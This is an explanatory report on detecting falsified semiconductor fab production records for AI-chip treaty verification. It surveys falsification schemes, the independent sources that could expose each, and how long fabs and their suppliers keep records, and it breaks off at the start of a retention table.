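# Detecting falsified semiconductor factory records by comparing independent sources

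## Fab records and why someone might falsify them

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Wafers move through the fab in lots, usually of 25. Software called the manufacturing execution system (MES) directs each lot from machine to machine and records where it went, when, and what happened to it there. This record is called the production log. Engineers use it mainly to find out why a batch of chips failed, but it is also the most detailed account of how much a fab has made.

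That also makes the log useful for verifying international limits on AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models. Several researchers have proposed agreements to set such limits. An inspector would want to know how many of these chips a country's fabs had produced, and a government with chips to hide would have reason to alter the log before the inspector arrived. To catch the alteration, the inspector can check the log against itself and against records that the forger does not control, such as the running totals inside the machines (tool counters), the service companies' files, purchase records and utility bills. The techniques come from fab practice, digital forensics, statistics and arms inspection. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the combined method on a working fab, so it is unclear how well it would work against a determined forger.

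### One lot, from wafer start to shipment

A 25-wafer lot that will become AI processors begins when a planner releases an order and the fab loads the blank wafers into a sealed carrier. At this moment, called the wafer start, the MES creates a record with a lot number, a product code, the customer's order, the time, the number of wafers and each wafer's identity code. It also attaches a route, the ordered list of steps the lot must pass through, with the type of tool (machine) and the recipe (stored settings) for each step.

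The route for an advanced processor has many hundreds of steps, often more than a thousand, and the lot may take three months to complete it. Most of the steps belong to a cycle that repeats for every layer of the chip: one tool deposits a film, another prints a pattern on it with light, a third etches the pattern into the film, and others implant, polish and clean. At each step the MES writes two entries. The "track-in" entry records the lot, the tool, the recipe and the time, and the "track-out" entry records the finishing time and the number of wafers that came out. In a modern fab the tools and the MES exchange these messages automatically, and people type very few of them. While running, each tool also produces trace data (readings of temperature, pressure, gas flow and so on), which normally go to a separate database.

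At intervals along the route, the lot goes to a measuring tool, which checks the thickness of a film or the width of a line, typically on a few of the wafers. The fab stores the results under the lot number. If a value falls outside its limits, the MES puts the lot on hold and records the reason, and later the name of the engineer who released it. Engineers may also strip off a badly printed pattern and print it again, split the lot in two for an experiment, or scrap a wafer. Each of these actions gets its own entry, and each scrapped wafer lowers the count. A lot that started with 25 wafers may finish with 23, so the number of wafers started never exactly matches the number finished, even in an honest fab.

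The electrical tests come last. A probe touches every die (a single chip that is still part of the wafer), and the test system stores a map of the good and bad ones. Some fabs have another company do this testing. The MES then closes the lot by recording a final count, a date and a destination, and sends the shipment details to the accounting software, which issues the invoice. The wafers go to a packaging plant, where the good dies are joined to memory.

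The largest AI dies are about 800 square millimetres, so a standard 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 60 of them and a full lot about 1,500. If every die worked, a million would take about 17,000 wafers, or 670 lots. Large fabs can start more than 17,000 wafers in a month, so a forger could hide a million chips by concealing only a small part of several years' output.

### Why an agreement needs the past as well as the present

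In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of chips outside monitoring, not their share of the world's total. They therefore reject the objection that monitoring fabs from the day the agreement begins would be enough because rapid improvements in AI chips and growing production would soon make older chips a small share of the total.

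Their own figures support them. The draft would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). They calculate that 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors would reach that limit in about 12 days, and 10,000 in just over a day. Ten thousand chips are only about 0.05% of a world stock of some 20 million.

Inspectors also cannot count on searches to find existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split the enforcement of such agreements into three tasks: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that have escaped it. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Satellite images reliably reveal a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, because a building of its size would not normally have such large cooling equipment. A facility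 with a hundredth of that computing power fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance.

According to the same analysis, though, if monitoring captures every new chip, the search for hidden ones has to succeed only once, when the agreement takes effect. The agreement therefore needs a reliable opening count. Inspectors who cannot see all the chips can still estimate how many should exist, starting with how many the fabs made. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts the working life of an AI chip at three to six years. Inspectors would therefore need records going back several years, and a fab may have deleted some of them in the ordinary course of business.

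### What current proposals ask of fabs

The published proposals are much more specific about future production than about past production. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that the main firms in the supply chain register their production sites and document every transfer and storage of components. Inspectors would audit inventories and use cameras and staff interviews to help check that each fab has the capacity it claims and makes nothing unauthorised. Scher and Thiergart think the world could set up such inspections within a year, but they have low confidence in most of their feasibility estimates and assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) raises the possibility that inspectors could use their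 access to cap the number of chips a fab makes or restrict it to approved designs.

The draft treaty goes further. Article VI would require monitoring from fabrication through testing and packaging until the chips reached a declared data centre. Production would stop at any site where chips could not be tracked, and the treaty's governing council could cap the number of AI chips made each year. The treaty leaves the monitoring methods to an annex.

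Scher and Thiergart know of no central tracking of existing chips. They contrast this with new chips, where fewer than 20 facilities do the cutting-edge fabrication. Scher and colleagues propose filling the gap with sales records. Chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the firms that build servers, would hand over records for the previous few years, and international inspectors would spot-check samples. Scher and colleagues expect that even a classified government programme will have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

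That assumption is fair for a country that buys its chips abroad, but weaker for one with its own fabs, where chips could go from the production line to a state laboratory without anything that looks like a sale. Those chips would be missing from a sales ledger but would appear in the production log, unless someone had altered it.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) make another proposal for dealing with existing chips in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The guarantees are secure processors, sealed in with an AI chip, that can prove to outsiders how someone has used the chip. Older chips lack these processors, so Aarne and Petrie suggest a census based on chip makers' records and any government registries. They expect high coverage because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*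 (2026) supports this, as it estimates that five American companies hold more than 70% of the world's AI computing power.

Aarne and Petrie warn that perfect coverage would be very hard to reach, particularly because governments may be able to influence companies under their jurisdiction "to falsify records". They think a census could still reduce the missing computing power to a level comparable with that of consumer chips, but they do not explain how anyone would recognise a falsified record.

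The warning matters because the forger may be a government. A company cheating on its own can change its own books, but comparing them with a supplier's could expose it. A government can pressure the fab, the chip designer and the server maker together, so that the production log and the sales ledger agree but are both false. It may also have a lot of money to spend. Scher and Thiergart assume opponents who would spend billions of dollars to defeat verification, because the rewards of breaking an agreement on AI could look very large. An inspector therefore gains little from comparing two records that one ministry can change, whether the falsehood lies in missing lots, false product codes or inflated scrap.

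### How many chips outsiders can trace today

Researchers have already made a rough count of the world's AI chips without access to fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) can be traced to the company that owns them. The rest are 1.12 million chips attributed to China and 3.36 million held by other owners, some known and some not. Locations are much harder to establish, because the facilities that researchers have identified from public sources house only about 15% of the total.

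Koopmanschap and Barten took these numbers from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset. "Traced" here means estimated, since nobody followed individual chips or read their serial numbers. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI divided the company's revenue among chip models with the help of remarks to investors, then divided each portion by an estimated price to get the number of chips. It allotted the chips to buyers according to their estimated shares of the revenue. Nvidia has disclosed that a handful of very large customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each one's share (Microsoft's was about 21% in 2024). Epoch AI compared these shares with what the companies spend on equipment and adjusted some of them.

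There is one good test of the revenue model, which is to compare its estimates with shipments disclosed by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said the company had shipped six million dies of its Blackwell generation by October 2025, excluding China. Each processor contains two dies, so that is three million processors. The model estimated 2.54 million, about 15% too few. For the previous generation, Hopper, it estimated 4.3 million processors, slightly more than Huang's four million. An inspector would also have to convert between units, because a fab's log counts wafers and dies while almost everyone else counts finished processors.

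Koopmanschap and Barten suppose that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100s entered China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American export controls, so smuggling alone could account for a good part of the million. A more basic weakness of the bound is that the count starts with reported revenue, so it leaves out chips that nobody reported selling, which are the chips a government would be most likely to make in secret.

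### Could a rival's chips be counted to within 5%?

People disagree about how precisely chips must be counted for an agreement to work, and whether anyone could achieve that precision. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that intelligence agencies in the United States and China could probably estimate the other side's chips to within 5% without much difficulty, partly because each government would be trying to demonstrate its own total during the negotiations. He thinks this would be precise enough for a minimal deal to reduce the number of chips. He also expects serious concealment to begin only late, so normal records from the earlier years will exist.

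According to a reply to Greenblatt, this is plausible, even likely, but not something to be confident about. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production from the research firm SemiAnalysis and from Bloomberg differ by 50%, and the reply expresses doubt that American or Chinese intelligence services will do better than independent researchers in the next few years. Official documents might settle the matter if governments wanted them to. But China and the United States could each quite rationally distrust what the other's manufacturers wrote about their own production, and time pressure would make the problem worse.

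The reply also shows why 5% may not be good enough. Deeper cuts require a more accurate count. Suppose a country has 100 chips and agrees to destroy 90, which should leave it with 10. If the other side failed to count five, the country keeps 15, which is 50% more than intended. (If the 90% cut applies only to the 95 counted chips, the country keeps 14.5.) With a 50% cut, the same undercount would leave 55 chips instead of 50, only 10% more than intended. With a 99% cut, it would leave six chips instead of one.

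The doubts about outside estimates seem justified on the evidence so far. The revenue model missed by 15% on a product of Nvidia, the company that discloses the most about its sales, and Epoch AI has to rely on third-party analysts' figures for Huawei. Greenblatt could still be right, because the agencies in Greenblatt's argument would have spies and, with luck, the records themselves, but the 5% figure depends heavily on those records being true. If nobody has a motive to lie until late, as Greenblatt suggests, the entries in a fab's log were probably correct when the MES recorded them. Someone could still change them years later, once an agreement was in prospect and the old numbers had become inconvenient.

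## List the ways to falsify output and the sources that would show each

Suppose a fab makes 252,000 wafers in a year, but its declared output (the figure it reports to an inspector) is 240,000. Someone has deleted every production log entry for the other 12,000 wafers, or 480 lots, so that the log matches the declared output. That is only 1,000 of the 21,000 wafers the fab makes each month, but 12,000 wafers hold about 720,000 of the largest AI dies. Even if only half of the dies worked, the state would have 360,000 processors that were not counted under the agreement.

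Deleting entries is the most obvious way to falsify a log, and there are at least five others. Some leave the wafer count correct, so an inspector who checked only the totals would miss them.

### Six ways to falsify output

A forger can delete lots so that they appear never to have started. On a route of a thousand steps, each lot leaves about 2,000 track-in and track-out entries in the MES, so 480 lots leave nearly a million, which one database command can delete. It is harder to hide that the wafers passed through the tools and used up silicon, gases and chemicals, because other systems recorded some of this.

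Relabelling means keeping the lots in the log but changing their product code, for example so that AI processors appear as phone chips. One production line can make both. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) report in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes a Kirin phone processor and Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor on the same class of process. They also report that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, changed only the name of its process, from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19, which sounded safely outside American export controls.

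Sometimes the customer does the relabelling. According to Patel and his co-authors, Huawei obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates contract chipmaking, by ordering through other Chinese firms such as Sophgo. The fab's log then contains a false customer, but nobody has changed the record after the event it describes, so a search for tampering would find nothing. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, confirms that fabs had great difficulty catching customers who misdescribed their chips.

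A forger can also log all the wafers but record good wafers as scrap or good dies as faulty. Tehranipoor (2018) notes in *Hardware Metering* that the fab decides or predicts the yield, which is the share of dies that work. If 40 of the 60 dies on each wafer work and the log shows 30, the forger gains 120,000 dies from 12,000 wafers without hiding any of them. A low yield need not look odd, because yields are typically much lower and more variable when a product is new, according to *Data Analytics and Stochastic Modeling in a Semiconductor Fab* (Bagchi, Baseman and colleagues, 2009), which used data from an IBM fab.

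Changing completion dates can help a forger when an agreement has a starting day. If a cap on production begins on 1 January, the forger can record lots finished in January and February as finished in the previous year. The combined total for the two years stays correct.

Falsely recording work as done in another building is useful when inspectors may enter only one of the buildings. SMIC again shows how this could happen. Patel and his co-authors explain that an automated overhead track carries wafers between two of its fabs, which in effect makes them one factory. American regulators treat them as two. One is on a list of restricted buyers, while the other can import advanced tools because it officially runs only older processes. A log could credit a lot's most revealing steps to whichever building attracted less attention.

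A forger can also invent records to hide the traces of another scheme. After deleting 12,000 wafers from the log, the forger still has invoices for the blank wafers and chemicals used to make them, and could explain the difference with false records of spills, spoiled deliveries or extra test wafers. Fabs run many wafers only to check that a tool is working and never sell them, so a few thousand more might seem plausible.

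All six schemes take place in a declared fab with declared tools. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) calls this under-reporting and treats it separately from hidden machines and undeclared fabs. It suggests that inspectors could detect under-reporting by fitting instruments to the machines or their power supply, monitoring purchases, and watching everything that leaves the site. Instruments cannot measure what a fab made before inspectors installed them, so inspectors checking past production depend on records that the fab and its suppliers kept for their own reasons.

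### Who writes each record and who could change it

An independent source is a record that the person altering the production log cannot also alter, and whose errors have different causes from the log's. A management report that draws its numbers from the MES is not independent, because a change to the MES will appear in the next report. A supplier's file is not independent either if the supplier copied the figure from a form that the fab's staff filled in.

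The table describes common arrangements, which will differ from one fab to another.

| Source | Who writes it | Who can alter it | Copy outside the fab? | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MES | MES software, from tool messages and staff entries | Database administrators, some engineers | Sometimes, in progress reports to customers | Lots, wafers and steps, by product |
| Tool logs and counters | Each tool's computers | Fab engineers, vendor technicians | Sometimes, in service reports | Wafers processed and hours run, by tool |
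| Wafer transport | Software that moves the carriers | Its administrators | Rarely | Carrier movements between tools and buildings |
| Trace data | Sensors, through a separate database | Administrators of that database | Rarely, apart from extracts sent to vendors | Process runs, usually by wafer |
| Maintenance database | Technicians | Maintenance staff, administrators | In part, in service reports | Repairs, replaced parts, test runs |
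| Purchasing | Buyers and accountants | Accounting staff | Yes, with suppliers and sometimes customs | Blank wafers, gases, chemicals and parts bought |
| Utility meters | The utility, and the fab for its own meters | The same two | Yes, at the utility | Electricity, water and gas, by site or building |
| Vendor files | Tool makers and service companies | The vendor | Yes | Tools delivered, visits, parts, counter readings |
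| Test and packaging | Test systems and the packaging plant | Whoever runs the test or the plant | Yes, if another company does the work | Dies tested, good dies and finished chips, by product |

A forger working alone would struggle to get access to all of these sources. *Industry Pushes For Fab Tool Security Standards* (LaPedus, 2020) cites a TSMC presentation that describes a large chipmaker with about 1,500 tools from 75 vendors. A single tool may contain eight computers, and the fab may run some 30 types of operating system. Many fabs also keep the tools on a network physically separate from the office network, so an accountant who can change an invoice may be unable to get into a tool's log. A director who can give orders to both the accountants and the staff who run the tools could have both records changed.

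SEMI's *Securing Fab Data* (2026), an industry association's summary of a conference session, warns that tool vendors often have more access to fab systems than they need and that fabs cannot see much of what the vendors do with it. A vendor could therefore falsify both the tool's log and its own file. The summary also observes that many fabs lack an accurate map of where their sensitive data are stored, so a forger may overlook a copy, but an inspector may not know to ask for it.

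Trace data are the closest thing to a second production log among the records inside the fab. At the IBM fab, Bagchi and his co-authors found that trace data generally existed for all wafers and all processes. They put the volume at a thousand or more sensor series per wafer per manufacturing day. Over a three-month route, 12,000 wafers would produce about a billion series. That volume offers little protection against someone who controls the database, but the forger has to keep the trace data consistent with the MES.

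Sources that a forger can't alter can still share an error. If an inspector estimates the number of wafers made from purchases of two chemicals, and both estimates rely on usage figures supplied by the fab, the second estimate adds little to the first. The statistics for combining the sources have to allow for this.

### Which sources would show which scheme

In the deletion example, the log shows 240,000 wafers, but the counter on a tool that processed every wafer exactly once should show 252,000. Purchases of blank wafers should also be higher than the log implies. Electricity use is less helpful, because a fab uses much of its power to keep the air clean and the tools ready even when production is low, so 5% more wafers raise electricity use by less than 5%.

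Other schemes need other sources.

| Scheme | Sources most likely to show it | Sources that may show nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting lots | Tool counters, trace data, blank-wafer purchases, vendor files | Electricity, if the deleted share is small |
| Relabelling | Mask records, test maps, packaging files, memory purchases | Wafer counters, blank-wafer purchases, electricity |
| False scrap or yield | Raw test results, packaging files, scrap receipts | Wafer counters, blank-wafer purchases, electricity |
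| Moving dates | Monthly bills, dated invoices, counter readings from service visits | A counter that someone reads only once, at the end |
| Assigning work to another building | Wafer transport, tool serial numbers, building meters | Purchases for the whole company |
| Inventing records | Trace data, waste and returns receipts from other companies | Purchase totals, which the forger has already matched |

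Relabelling and false scrap are hard to detect because they leave the total unchanged. If the forger relabels the 12,000 wafers instead of deleting them, the log, the counters and the purchases all show 252,000 wafers, and the inspector learns nothing about the AI chips. Monitoring raw materials may not help much either, since Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear whether they are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking. The inspector needs records that depend on which product was made.

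Mask records are one way to detect a fab that reports AI processors as phone chips. Masks are the patterned plates through which a lithography tool projects light onto the wafer, and each chip design needs its own set. The tool normally logs which mask it loads. If it used an AI processor's masks on 12,000 wafers, those wafers did not become phone chips. An outside company may have made the masks and kept a record of the order, although some leading fabs make their own.

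The forger also has to account for chips that never existed. A wafer with room for 60 large AI dies has room for roughly 600 phone processors of 100 square millimetres. A forger who passes off 12,000 wafers as phone processor wafers must therefore explain where as many as seven million processors went, and no phone maker will have a record of receiving them. A clever forger would choose a product with a less visible market, or claim that most of the dies were faulty.

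Packaging companies can supply more direct evidence. Under rules that BIS, the American export control agency, issued in January 2025, certain chips need an export licence unless they meet one of three conditions. One is that an approved packaging company has verified the chip's transistor count, which is far higher for a large AI processor than for a phone chip. But the rules are recent, and a chip that a Chinese fab makes for domestic use could go through a Chinese packaging plant without this check.

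High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most advanced AI chips, is another product-specific item. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. If each of the 360,000 hidden processors needed five stacks, as an H100 does, someone would have had to buy 1.8 million stacks. But the purchase may have come years earlier. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, reports that Huawei stockpiled both memory and chip dies before export controls took effect. Memory sales therefore limit how many processors a company could have assembled, but do not show when the fab made the dies. Identifiers in the chips would be better evidence, if someone had recorded them before the forger had a reason to change the list.

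False scrap is easier to catch if the forger records it as happening before the wafer's last step. A wafer recorded as broken at step 400 should not have trace data from step 700, and the tools at the later steps will have counted more wafers than the log shows. A careful forger would record the wafer as scrapped only after the last step, or report the true number of wafers but understate the number of good dies. The tool counters, purchases and electricity use would then match the falsified records.

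This leaves the raw test results, the packaging plant's count of the dies it received, and the scrap itself. A 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 125 grams, so 12,000 of them would make 1.5 tonnes of silicon, and the company that collects the fab's waste should have some record of it. Aarne and Petrie propose that a trusted facility destroy failed devices containing their secure processors, so that nobody can pass off working ones as failures. An inspector has only the paperwork for wafers supposedly scrapped years ago.

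### If the state controls the fab and its suppliers

The main objection to comparing these sources is that a government that can make a production log and a sales ledger agree might also be able to falsify nearly every other source in the table to match, including the electricity company's bills and the domestic suppliers' files. Disagreement among the sources would still be some evidence of falsification, because a government has no obvious reason to plant evidence against itself.

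Which parties remain outside the government's control matters a good deal. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) examines a related problem, in which people at several stages of chip production conspire to hide a malicious circuit in a chip. It rates the threat at 10 out of 10 if everyone relevant is involved, 8 without the manufacturer, and 6 without the designer, because the designer knows best where to hide the circuit. The scores are rough judgements and don't cover falsified logs, but the same reasoning applies. A foreign company that services lithography tools and has recorded their counter readings is more useful to an inspector than a foreign supplier of clean-room gloves.

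For Chinese fabs, foreign tool makers are probably the most valuable outside source. Patel and his co-authors estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024. They also thought that if the United States blocked all equipment and service with any American content, China's existing advanced fabs would be severely handicapped within six months, if they could run at all. Fabs this dependent on foreign parts and engineers should have left plenty of evidence in foreign records.

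Those files have gaps, some caused by export controls. American citizens and companies are not allowed to service restricted equipment, so American service records may stop at the fabs that most interest an inspector. Chinese tool makers are also taking over some of the service work. A vendor's delivery address shows only where a tool went first. Patel and his co-authors describe how a buyer can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab, restricted or not.

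Beijing cannot alter an American vendor's records, but Washington could, so China could reasonably suspect them. For the same reason, an inspector of American fabs would want to see Dutch and Japanese records. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) argues for verification by neutral third parties and for ways to share data without revealing trade secrets. It also concludes that no single technique is enough, although it is about the integrity of chips rather than the number made.

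Foreign customers can help more narrowly. They know how many wafers they ordered and received, so a forger would be unwise to relabel secret lots as theirs. Domestic customers might notice missing capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes an acute shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity. If a fab that crowded made 1,000 wafers a month for a secret customer, some other company would go without wafers it wanted. That company's managers might well wonder where the capacity went, though they would be taking a large risk if they told a foreign inspector.

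Scher and Thiergart suggest using interviews, leaks and whistleblowers. A worker may know that the fab had a secret customer, or that someone ordered changes to the database, but is unlikely to know whether annual output was 240,000 wafers or 252,000. Insiders could also tamper with production records, as the blogger nacicankaya warns in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. The post mentions three people whom Taiwanese authorities detained in August 2025 over the alleged theft of TSMC trade secrets. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images from TSMC screens. Such access could also expose a forgery, since an employee who can photograph a process recipe can also photograph the original log.

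A country that made its own tools, memory and packaging, and could count on its staff to keep quiet, could probably hide 5% of its past output from outsiders. China does not seem to have been in that position in the mid-2020s. Hiding output will become easier as Chinese suppliers replace foreign ones, but an inspector checking earlier years would still benefit from China's reliance on foreign suppliers at the time.

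### Why these checks cannot find an undeclared fab

Cross-checking compares a fab's declaration with other records of the same fab. If the 12,000 extra wafers came from a second, undeclared fab, the first fab would really have made 240,000, and its log, counters, invoices and electricity bills would all be true and agree. This comparison would reveal the second fab only if that fab took something from the first, such as a delivery of blank wafers.

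Nuclear inspectors have had the same difficulty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* explains that the standard inspection agreements gave the International Atomic Energy Agency very little ability to establish that a country had no undeclared facilities. The agency started using satellite images only in the 1990s, after it had failed to detect some of these facilities. To find secret fabs, the paper suggests using satellites and other national intelligence, inspecting suspicious sites at short notice, and monitoring the sales of companies that supply fabs. Monitoring sales has to start with each supplier's full customer list, because a declared fab's purchase records won't show what a secret fab bought.

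A completely secret fab for advanced AI chips seems unlikely for now. Koopmanschap and Barten consider one infeasible for the next few years because it would be too large and complex. Scher and Thiergart likewise think that secretly building a whole chip supply chain would be very difficult, and that international rules with a whistleblower programme might be enough to detect one. A secret fab could become more likely if an agreement had to cover much weaker chips, which simpler fabs can make, or if someone invented a way to make AI chips without an enormous factory. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the second possibility as speculative and unlikely to happen soon.

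A visible fab with an uncertain purpose is a more immediate concern. Patel and his co-authors point to Pengjin High-Tech, a startup that was building a clean room across the street from PXW, a maker of advanced chips on the American restricted list. They place both in Huawei's network. Pengjin said it would make a different kind of chip and could import nearly all the equipment that PXW could not. Satellite images show the two buildings but not which wafers go through them. An inspector would need both companies' production logs to find that out, and the companies would have to have kept them.

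## Find out which records still exist

Fabs routinely delete records, mostly to keep their software fast. Semiconductor Digest's *Optimizing fab performance with MES-database active archiving* (2003) explains that a large MES database responds slowly, which delays lots and can cost a fab several thousand dollars an hour. A missing record is therefore not in itself a sign of cheating. An inspector looking for the 12,000 hidden wafers first has to work out which records should still exist and which the fab will soon delete.

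### Four ways records disappear

Fabs eventually purge most production records from their databases. Each type of record has a retention period, and a program deletes the records that have passed it, often every night. Many fabs first copy the old records to files, tape or cheaper disks, but these copies can be hard to use. An MES database spreads its data over hundreds of tables, and sometimes only the MES software contains the rules that connect them. If the fab has since replaced that software, the archived tables may be hard to interpret. Companies rarely open most of their archives, so nobody may notice the problem until an inspector asks for a particular lot's records.

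Factories usually summarize trace data before deleting the raw readings. A typical sensor takes ten readings a second, according to an engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Too Much Fab And Test Data, Low Utilization* (January 2021). With about 500 tools and 100,000 wafers a quarter, the total reaches petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). yieldWerx, which sells data software to chipmakers, describes engineers keeping the raw readings in fast storage for three months and data calculated from them for longer. PDF Solutions' *Analysis Ready FDC in the Age of AI and Big Data* describes the usual calculation, which reduces the readings from part of a processing step to a few numbers, such as the mean.

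A two-minute step produces 1,200 readings from each sensor, and the fab may keep only their average and a few other summary figures. Investigators can still count wafers if the fab has a set of averages for each one. But invented records are harder to recognise without the full readings, because a forger can make up a plausible average much more easily than 1,200 plausible readings from each of several dozen sensors.

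The logs inside the tools probably don't last as long as the records in the central databases. Computers with limited storage often use a circular log, in which each new entry overwrites the oldest. Many fab tools probably do this, with busy tools overwriting their history sooner than idle ones. Microsoft's SQL Server, which some MES products run on, similarly keeps only 100 rows of history for each scheduled job by default, so the history of a nightly purge covers two months at most.

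Servicing a tool can erase the history of its counters. If a counter shows the wafers processed since a technician last replaced a part, the technician will normally set it back to zero at the next replacement. A new control computer might also start from zero unless someone transfers the old total. Both are inferences from how such counters usually work. After a reset, the earlier reading survives only if a person or a program recorded it elsewhere. Wang, Liu and colleagues note in *Equipment Data is Valuable Only When it is Accessible* that some data appear only on a tool's own screen or instrument panel, so some readings may never have left the tool.

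### How long fabs and their suppliers keep records

The 2003 article gives a minimum retention period of five years for most fabs and seven for those that supply carmakers. Fabs that make chips for medical devices, aircraft or defence might need to keep data for 25 years. A typical fab kept only the latest one or two years of data online in the MES. The article was written by employees of companies that sold archiving software, and its figures are more than 20 years old, but later figures are similar. Semiconductor Engineering reports 10 to 15 years under military and automotive contracts, and PDF Solutions' *Semiconductor Manufacturing Data 101* gives 5 to 15 years, depending on the customer and the use.

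How long a company keeps its records can vary a good deal by product. In its quality guidelines of October 2023, Texas Instruments describes more than 50 categories of record, with retention periods that depend on the market. It keeps lot histories for 15 years for automotive chips and for a shorter, undisclosed period for other chips. It can change any of these periods without notice.

The American chipmaker onsemi has each factory's MES archive its own records under a company-wide policy, but also copies lot transactions to a central inventory system. If a factory's log had a gap, an inspector could look for the missing lots in the central system. But that system isn't an independent source, because onsemi designed the connection to keep the two systems in agreement.

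Suppliers may keep their records longer than the fab does. Texas Instruments requires its suppliers to keep lot-tracing records for at least 15 years, and Qorvo's *Supplier Quality Manual*, revised in June 2026, requires production and inspection records to be kept for at least ten years after shipment. But Micron (2024) requires its suppliers to keep quality records only while the product is active and for one calendar year afterwards, unless the parties agree otherwise. Micron makes high-bandwidth memory, so a supplier could discard its records for an old generation of that memory while the AI chips containing it were still running.

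Administrative systems delete records on their own schedules. Oracle's *Extend Support to Additional Tables for Purge Handling* describes a standard purge that removes manufacturing transactions and serial numbers from its warehouse software after five years. SAP's *Genealogy Rules*, for an older MES, sets a default of only 30 days for some data on the components used. Electricity companies may also discard detailed readings quickly. The meter software in Oracle's *Configuration During Implementation* includes settings for deleting initial readings after 30, 60 or 90 days. Monthly bills are probably kept for years because accountants need them, but they can't show whether a fab was busy on a particular night.

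### Do any of these rules cover AI processors?

Fabs keep records longer for chips used in cars, medical devices, aircraft and weapons, where a fault can lead to a recall or a lawsuit many years later. An AI processor for a data centre would normally come under the fab's general rule, which may be about five years. AI chips last three to six years, so the production records could disappear while the chip still worked. A military contract might require a longer period for a processor made for an army, but an army with a secret programme could also order the fab to destroy the records.

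American export law covers some AI processors. BIS's *§ 762.6 Period of retention* (2025) requires companies to keep the relevant records for five years from the latest of several events, including the export and any later transfer they know of. If a company exported a processor in 2023 and knew that the buyer sent it to another country in 2026, the company would have to keep the records until 2031. The trade consultant Michael Ford says the period for transactions related to sanctions is now ten years.

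This helps with chips that cross a border. BIS's *Part 762* applies the record-keeping duty to exports from the United States and to their known later movements, so it would not normally cover a Chinese fab that made processors for a Chinese ministry. It also concerns transaction records, which need not include the thousand steps in the production log. BIS's January 2025 rules for fabs may add further duties for some AI chips. None of the chipmakers whose retention periods appear above makes leading AI processors, and TSMC or SMIC may keep records for quite different periods.

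### How one MES deletes a lot

Critical Manufacturing, which sells an MES to chipmakers and other manufacturers, publishes enough documentation to follow a lot's records from the factory floor to deletion. According to its *Database Jobs*, the software copies new data every minute from the live database to a separate history database. Every five hours, it removes the copied history from the live database. A daily purge then permanently removes finished lots that have passed their retention period.

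According to Critical Manufacturing's *Data Purge*, that period starts when the record is last modified, not when the lot is finished. Suppose the fab has set it to 365 days and two lots finish on 10 March 2025. If nobody touches the first lot's record again, the software will delete it in March 2026. If someone changes the second lot's product code on 1 February 2026, that record should remain in the live database until February 2027. An inspector visiting in summer 2026 could find it there after the records of nearly all other lots finished in March 2025 were gone.

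This could help expose relabelling, because the records of the 480 relabelled lots might survive as a group. It would not help with deleted lots, which leave no record. Records can also survive for honest reasons, such as a correction after a customer's complaint. A forger who bypassed the MES and changed the database directly might also leave the modification date unchanged.

Records in the history database last longer. According to Critical Manufacturing's *Partitioning*, the software normally divides history into monthly blocks, and a fab can also have it delete finished lots after a set time, by default 1,800 days (almost five years). Critical Manufacturing's *Archiving* explains that the software first exports a block to text files, compares them with the original, and deletes the block only if no rows are missing. The text files are then the only copy, apart from any backups. If the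 fab leaves the retention setting empty, the software never exports or deletes the blocks.

The documentation is unclear about whether the 1,800 days start when a lot is completed or when it is purged from the live database. If they start at the purge, an edited lot could also end up in a later monthly block than the lots that finished at the same time.

Purge rules differ in other products. According to AVEVA's *Understand purge runtime behavior* (2024), the purge of work orders also depends on the date of the last edit. In the software described in Dassault Systèmes' *Delmia Apriso archiving & MPI*, the administrator chooses which date to count from. An inspector therefore needs the actual settings as well as the written policy.

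AVEVA's purge can also leave gaps that look suspicious. When it deletes a work order, it deletes the related records without checking their dates, so it may delete some before they are due. If an error interrupts the purge, the software cannot restore the related records it has already deleted, even though the main record may remain. This could look as though someone had deleted the job's details by hand. If the fab still has the system's error messages from that night, they should show whether a failed purge was the cause.

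### What probably survives after ten years

The table lists estimates of what an inspector could recover if nobody had deliberately destroyed records. The last column shows which estimates are based on published retention periods or settings and which are inferences.

| Record | After 3 months | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Basis |
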